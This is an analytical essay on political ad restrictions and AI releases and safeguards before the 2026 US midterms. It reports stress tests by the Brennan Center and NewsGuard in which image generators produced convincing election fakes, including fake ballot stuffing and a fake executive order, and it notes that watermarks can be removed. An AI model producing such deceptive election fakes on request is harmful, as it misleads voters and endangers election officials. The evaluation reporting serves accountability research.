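In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested what happens when people see no political ads. They studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The participants knew the study might change what they saw, but they didn't know it concerned ads. From 24 September to 3 November 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw other ads in place of all political ones. Another Facebook group stopped seeing only the political ads that advertisers had targeted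 using their own data, such as uploaded lists of people. A control group on each platform kept its normal feed, which on Facebook contained an average of 23 political ads a week.

Meta paid for the research and employed some of the researchers, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their plan in advance and chose nine main outcomes, including political knowledge, polarisation, belief that the election was legitimate, turnout and vote choice. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of the nine after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes.

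The null results are informative because the 95% confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, polarisation, perceived legitimacy and political participation. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other participants. The intervals also exclude a change in self-reported turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points.

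To measure vote choice, Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1, and anything else as 0. A change of 0.01 in the average is therefore a one-point change in the margin between the candidates. Removing all political ads did not change the average by more than 0.027, or 2.7 points. (The paper gives the turnout and vote limits in "percentage points", but they appear to be proportions.)

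The way political ads were used helps explain the result. Campaigns mostly showed them to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer ads than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential ads on Facebook, 46% were meant to raise donations and only 26% to persuade.

### What an undetected effect can hide

A limit of 2.7 points is precise for a study of this kind, but Biden won Georgia by about 0.24 points. In a further analysis, Allcott and colleagues estimated how many net votes the ads won for each user's own party. The estimate was 2 per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, or 2.2 in either direction. Intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, so shrinking 2.2 to 0.24 would take this many times as many people:

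(2.2 / 0.24)² ≈ 84

The analysis used 24,546 people, so the larger study would need about two million. A company considering a release hold has even less chance of measuring the benefit, because it usually can't shield a random half of voters from the new model's fakes. The burden of a restriction is much easier to see. White could say what he spent and whose help he needed, but nobody can count the voters a restriction protected. A benefit too small to detect may still be real, and people will disagree about whether it justifies a burden on identifiable campaigns.

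The experiment also didn't test Facebook's pause. It removed political ads for individual participants while campaigns kept advertising to everyone else, so the participants' friends still saw the ads and campaigns had no reason to change their plans. When a company stops all political ads, campaigns lose donations and move their money elsewhere. Axios' *Facebook to lift political ad ban imposed after November election* (2021) reported that much of this money went to places such as smart TVs, where outsiders could see less about who was advertising. The researchers had planned to continue into December and might have learned about the period after the vote, but Facebook's pause removed the ads for the control group too.

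The results are also weak evidence about the effects of deceptive fakes. A typical ad in the study asked a Democrat to give money to Biden. The average effect of such ads could be close to zero even if a forged confession, or a false report that a candidate had withdrawn, could change many votes. Allcott and colleagues add that ads may have larger effects earlier in a campaign or in elections where opinions are less settled.

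The burden on people who obey the rules carries over most directly to AI. Facebook's restrictions applied to advertisers who had proved their identity and declared their ads as political, while critics had long complained that undeclared political ads got through. Delaying the release of a video generator would similarly affect a candidate who wanted a cheap, labelled campaign film, while a well-funded rival could hire an editor and a forger could use an older tool.

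### Later limits on political ads

Meta has blocked new political ads in the last week before every US general election since 2020. In 2022, Votebeat, a news site about how elections are run, reported that the rule also covered state and local election offices, whose ads tell people how to vote. Meta said that year that it had no plans to extend the restriction past election day. In 2024, it announced the day before the vote that it would extend the block until later that week, according to *Upcoming 2024 Restriction Period for US ads*. The extension was short compared with the one in 2020, and ads that had already run could continue.

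Meta (2026) announced the restriction for the 2026 midterms in February, giving the usual reason that there may not be enough time to contest new claims. Campaigns had more than eight months' notice, compared with less than eight weeks in 2020. The longer notice helps small campaigns, but the rule is still easy to break by accident. Greenwood (2026) warned that Meta's systems could take up to 24 hours to record that someone had seen an ad, so an ad that first ran on the last permitted day might not qualify.

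Meta stopped all political, electoral and social issue ads in the European Union on 6 October 2025, with no end date, though politicians can still post for free. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to new EU rules on transparency and targeting, which the company called unworkable.

Enforcing that ban has been difficult. In Hungary, a group called NEM ran 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos between October 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to *The Houdini Ads*, published by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. Meta eventually labelled 89 of the ads as political, but by then NEM had spent at least €148,000 on them. The most popular video had 28 million views, in a country of fewer than ten million people, while comparable videos without advertising got between 14,000 and 57,000. This difference suggests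 that controlling paid promotion could greatly reduce the audience for some AI fakes if a platform recognises the ads before they run, though views don't show that anyone changed their mind.

OpenAI has also chosen a permanent ban on political ads. Digital Watch's *OpenAI says ChatGPT advertisements remain limited to the US* reports that OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and placed them below the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *Ad policies* exclude political content all year, so campaigns don't have to plan around a deadline and there is no end date to postpone. The policy doesn't apply to the chatbot's answers, although in experiments conversations with chatbots have changed opinions more than campaign ads usually do.

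## AI releases and safeguards before the US midterms of 2026

AI companies kept releasing image and video models until shortly before the midterms on 3 November 2026. Bernard's comparison of the midterm plans that the main companies had published by June lists watermarks, usage rules and monitoring teams, but no pause on releases. The midterms therefore show how these measures worked while voters and forgers could use nearly all the newest tools.

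### What companies released, and when

*AI video model release tracker (2026)* (Li, 2026) lists selected video releases and withdrawals. Li runs Magic Hour, a company that offers AI video tools. The table combines dates from that list with dates for OpenAI's image generators.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Output | Distance from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | MiniMax H3, open-weight version | Video | 92 days before |
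| 11 August | Lightricks LTX-2.5 | Video | 84 days before |
| 27 August | Google Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Video | 68 days before |
| 8 September | OpenAI ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Images | 56 days before |
| 15 October | Kuaishou Kling 4.0 | Video | 19 days before |
| 4 November | OpenAI Images 2.6 | Images | 1 day after |

Companies released text models in these months too. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, for example, dates from September.

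Of the models in the table, a 30-day hold would have delayed only Kling 4.0, and a 60-day hold would also have delayed Images 2.5. Even a 90-day hold, the length of South Korea's ban on realistic AI campaign material, would have missed the open-weight version of MiniMax H3 by two days. That release has the best case for a delay, because MiniMax can't recall the files once people have them. The files contain only the base model, and MiniMax keeps the step that produces sharper, 2K video on its own servers. American regulators would also have had trouble enforcing a hold on MiniMax or Kuaishou, because both companies are Chinese.

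OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 exactly eight weeks before the vote. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) advertised more natural lighting, richer textures and more reliable editing, and said people were already making over 3 billion images a week with the company's tools. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document OpenAI published the same day, warned that the added realism could allow more convincing political deepfakes without safeguards. OpenAI relied on filters that check the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

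OpenAI released the next version, Images 2.6, on 4 November, the day after the midterms (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). The date alone doesn't show that OpenAI delayed the release because of the election. Images 2.6 mainly offered faster generation, short animations and finer editing. OpenAI had more reason to hold back Images 2.5, because it had written that that model's realism posed a risk.

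Some other decisions could be mistaken for election holds. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April and ended developers' access on 24 September, 40 days before the vote. Its stated reason was to move computing power to robotics simulations, according to RCTV (2026), which also reports that Sora cost an estimated $15 million a day to run at its peak and earned only $2.1 million from in-app purchases in its lifetime. Google shut down preview versions of its Veo 3.1 video generator 12 days before the vote, but directed developers to newer models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, which would have been a concern in any year.

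### What companies did instead

In March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to technology companies recommending ways to prevent deceptive election content and make it less believable. He had sent similar letters before the 2024 elections. Bernard found that by June, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed plans for the midterms. Meta's plan covered labels and advertising but had no information about safeguards for its own chatbot. Microsoft didn't seem to have updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy.

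OpenAI adds two kinds of provenance data to its images: a signed record attached to the file, in a format called C2PA, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that the watermark can survive a screenshot, while the record holds more information. This partly answers Harper's objection that a screenshot can strip out an attached record. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks for both. Bernard notes that, according to the tool's FAQ, a determined person can remove them.

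Before the midterms, California began requiring companies to include provenance data in AI images and to offer free detection tools. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots didn't check for this data. Because the data is invisible, it helps voters only if the app where they see an image, or the chatbot they ask about it, checks for it.

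OpenAI prohibits using its tools to make or distribute large volumes of messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but it allows campaigns to use them for translation, internal briefings and administrative work. Bernard points out that this is looser than OpenAI's formal usage policy, which bans any use for political campaigning. Campaigns could reasonably have been unsure which rule applied.

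OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have teams that investigate misuse, and Anthropic tested whether its models would help with election abuses, including running a campaign on their own. Social media companies had to watch for material made with other developers' tools. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) describes a review of six platforms by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation. The review found that platforms had moved some election oversight from professional fact-checkers and safety staff to automated systems and user contributions. Companies disclosed little about how those systems worked, so outsiders couldn't easily judge whether the change had made voters less safe.

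### Early access for election defenders

New models can be good at finding security flaws, and an attack on voter records or vote-counting systems could disrupt an election without changing any voter's mind. By June, OpenAI had responded by offering companies that make voting systems its most capable models for cyber defence and a tool that finds and helps fix flaws in computer code. To qualify, a manufacturer had to be registered with the US Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting equipment.

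OpenAI said in its October update that it had also offered special access to state election authorities, and that access would be free for manufacturers and states. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including some in the US government, but Bernard found no programme specifically for elections.

This is a form of staged release in which defenders get a model while access for everyone else remains limited. An approaching election is a reason to start it earlier, because a manufacturer needs time to fix the flaws it finds. States commonly require testing and certification before officials can install changed voting software, so a flaw found in October may still be there in November. Withholding the model from everyone until after the vote would have deprived defenders of this help, and would have protected election systems only if attackers had no other model of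 similar ability.

Outsiders can't easily judge the benefit because OpenAI hasn't said how many manufacturers or states accepted its offer, or how many flaws they fixed. The offer went to manufacturers and state authorities, but counties and towns run most American polling places, often with very few technical staff.

### How image generators responded to tests

The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots and media generators between February and August. In one part, researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and similar subjects, based on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. Ahmed reports all six consistently refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but made some smaller mistakes. Claude, for instance, rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when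 party observers are present, which no state requires.

The results for images, video and audio were much worse. Every tool produced convincing fakes. They included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on people registering voters.

In October the researchers repeated the image tests. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one of the six companies, OpenAI. ChatGPT now responded with cartoons to requests about election fraud, and its fast mode, which had been more permissive than its slower mode in the spring, had become stricter.

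Google and Meta had made convincing fakes easier to produce. EconoTimes reports that Gemini's images were more realistic than in the spring and no longer had a visible watermark, though they kept the invisible one. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, which it had refused to do in April, although Ahmed notes that some of the text was garbled. The other tools changed little.

OpenAI described its cartoon rule publicly on 20 October. The rule covers images that show election interference or could discourage people from voting, but allows illustration and social commentary. OpenAI could apply it to a model already in use, so it didn't need to withhold anything. The company released Images 2.5, a new and more realistic generator, during the campaign, between the two rounds of tests, and it improved more than any other company tested.

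Eight days later, NewsGuard reported a much worse result for OpenAI, whose new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). NewsGuard almost certainly tested Images 2.5, since it had been available for 50 days. In NewsGuard's August 2024 test, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had refused all five prompts about the American presidential campaign.

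The Brennan Center's and NewsGuard's findings can both be right. The Brennan Center asked for fakes about voting and election fraud, which the cartoon rule covers. NewsGuard asked for fakes about candidates, and OpenAI ended its general refusal of those requests in March 2025.

It is harder to reconcile NewsGuard's 80% with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce images that break its policies, and an automated system judged the results. The political category came out like this:

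| Model | Produced an acceptable image | Blocked | Produced an image that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

These percentages are consistent with three, two and one failures on a test of 282 prompts. A drop from three failures to one could easily be chance, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in failure rates is statistically significant.

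Most of the gap between 0.35% and 80% probably comes from what each organisation counted as a failure. OpenAI's system produced an image that OpenAI considered acceptable for about 90% of the political prompts, and NewsGuard might have counted some of those images as false claims about a candidate. But OpenAI's rules also restrict "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", so different definitions may not explain the whole gap. The prompts differed too, and OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

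Images 2.5 and its predecessor failed OpenAI's test at similar rates. Delaying Images 2.5 would therefore have left people with a generator about as likely to make political fakes on request, though the fakes would have looked somewhat less real.

### AI in campaign advertising

Much of the AI content that reached voters came from campaigns and their allies, who paid to promote it. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, puts that spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the ads.

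The $187 million measures spending on showing the ads, so it is weak evidence of how much AI they contained or whether they deceived anyone. An expensive ad may contain only a few seconds of AI footage in place of stock video. The comparison with 2024 implies that the same count found less than about $62,000 that year. If the 2024 count missed even one large ad, the true increase was far smaller than 3,000-fold.

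By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% had no AI disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Some were harmless substitutes for stock footage, but one was a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, delivering a monologue he never gave.

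Party campaigns were openly using deepfakes well before the autumn. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), a March entry in a database of AI incidents, describes realistic videos that misrepresented candidates. They came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's official campaign organisation for the Senate. Voters could find out who was responsible and judge the party for it, which they can't do with an anonymous fake like the Slovak recording. But viewers who know who paid for a video may still not realise that the candidate never said the words.

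The committee's videos were circulating seven months before the vote, too early to fall within the 90-day window in South Korea's law or the 120-day window in California's. They also came before every release in the table above, so delaying those models could not have stopped them.

### How common AI was in ordinary campaign material

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examines everyday campaign material from 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office. The study appeared around the midterms, but its data cover 2023 to 2025. Detection software flagged generative AI content in 7.6% of nearly 30,000 texts from websites, emails and X, and in 6.1% of about 104,500 images.

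The image figure is shakier than it looks. Gueorguieva and colleagues used a language model as the detector and checked it on 340 images, half of them AI-made. It disagreed with the existing labels on real images in 5.2% of all 340 cases. Because only half the images were real, that means it wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones:

0.052 × 340 ÷ 170 ≈ 0.10

At that error rate, the detector would flag about 10% of campaign images even if none came from AI, but it flagged only 6.1%. Presumably it made fewer mistakes on ordinary campaign photographs, or some labels in the check were wrong. Either way, 6.1% isn't a reliable estimate of the true share. The text estimate came from a commercial detector with a better record in independent tests, though many posts on X were too short for it to judge well.

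The trend is more believable because the researchers used the same detectors for every year. AI content increased significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures. Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers on the study's measure of AI use. This only weakly supports the idea that AI helps candidates with less money, since better-funded campaigns also used slightly more AI.

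Almost nobody disclosed AI use. The researchers found one general disclosure in all the website text and no labels on the 505 posts with images that the detector flagged, though some of those images may have been real photographs. State deepfake laws made no clear difference overall. Most of them apply only to deceptive material, so a candidate who uses ChatGPT to polish a policy page has no reason to consider them.

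Campaigns were also starting to use chatbots to talk with voters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that these chatbots could give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. OpenAI's ban on large-scale campaign messages should rule out some of these chatbots on its own models, but campaigns can use other developers' models. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have changed more minds than advertisements have, so a count of AI ads may leave out the more persuasive use of AI.

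### Covert operations

In early October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent journalists and write their articles. According to Ahmed, the operatives tried to place nearly 100 fabricated stories by seven fake reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence operations, said the articles seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets were publishing them.

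Chatbots had been able to write plausible news stories for years, so the operatives didn't need a new model. Because they used an OpenAI account, the company had a chance to catch them, which it wouldn't have had if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers. An editor who asked to speak to the reporter on video might still have caught them, at least until video fakes became good enough to hold a live conversation.

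By 26 October, NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes. Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud, and 17 started on X. The count also includes 24 segments on national cable news. NewsGuard didn't establish how many of the claims involved AI, and people can make false allegations of fraud without it.

Such claims can do harm even if they don't change any votes. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said in an interview, Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it related to AI.

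### Effects on votes and trust

A month after the midterms, no published study seems to have estimated how many votes AI content changed. The Brennan Center and NewsGuard tests show what the tools will produce, and the spending totals show how much campaigns paid to promote AI content, but neither shows whether people who saw the Talarico video voted differently from people who didn't.

Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* cites a pre-election poll by the Rainey Center in which 62% of voters said false or misleading content was their greatest concern about AI in politics. About one in five had used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote, or said they might. To find out whether the campaign reduced trust, researchers would need to ask the same people again and compare those who saw many AI ads with those who saw few.

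Chatbots' mistakes about voting rules are a more direct danger, and Innovating for the Public Good was still finding them in October.

### What a hold would have changed

If the companies had agreed to a 60-day hold before the midterms, Images 2.5, Kling 4.0, and any text models due in September and October would have stayed unavailable to the public until after the vote.

Kling 4.0 came out four days after the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI videos, so nobody could have used it to make them. Some campaigns may have used Images 2.5 for still pictures in those videos, but they had plenty of other generators. The Iranian operation relied on abilities that ChatGPT already had. Every image generator that the Brennan Center tested in the spring, months before Images 2.5 existed, could make fake evidence of election fraud.

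The hold could have prevented a few late fakes that needed the extra realism of Images 2.5 or the longer clips of Kling 4.0 to be convincing. Nobody has publicly identified such a fake from the midterms, though one may still be found. Someone faking footage of a ballot count would probably have preferred the newer tools, but could also have used LTX-2.5 or MiniMax H3, which were available to download before the hold began.
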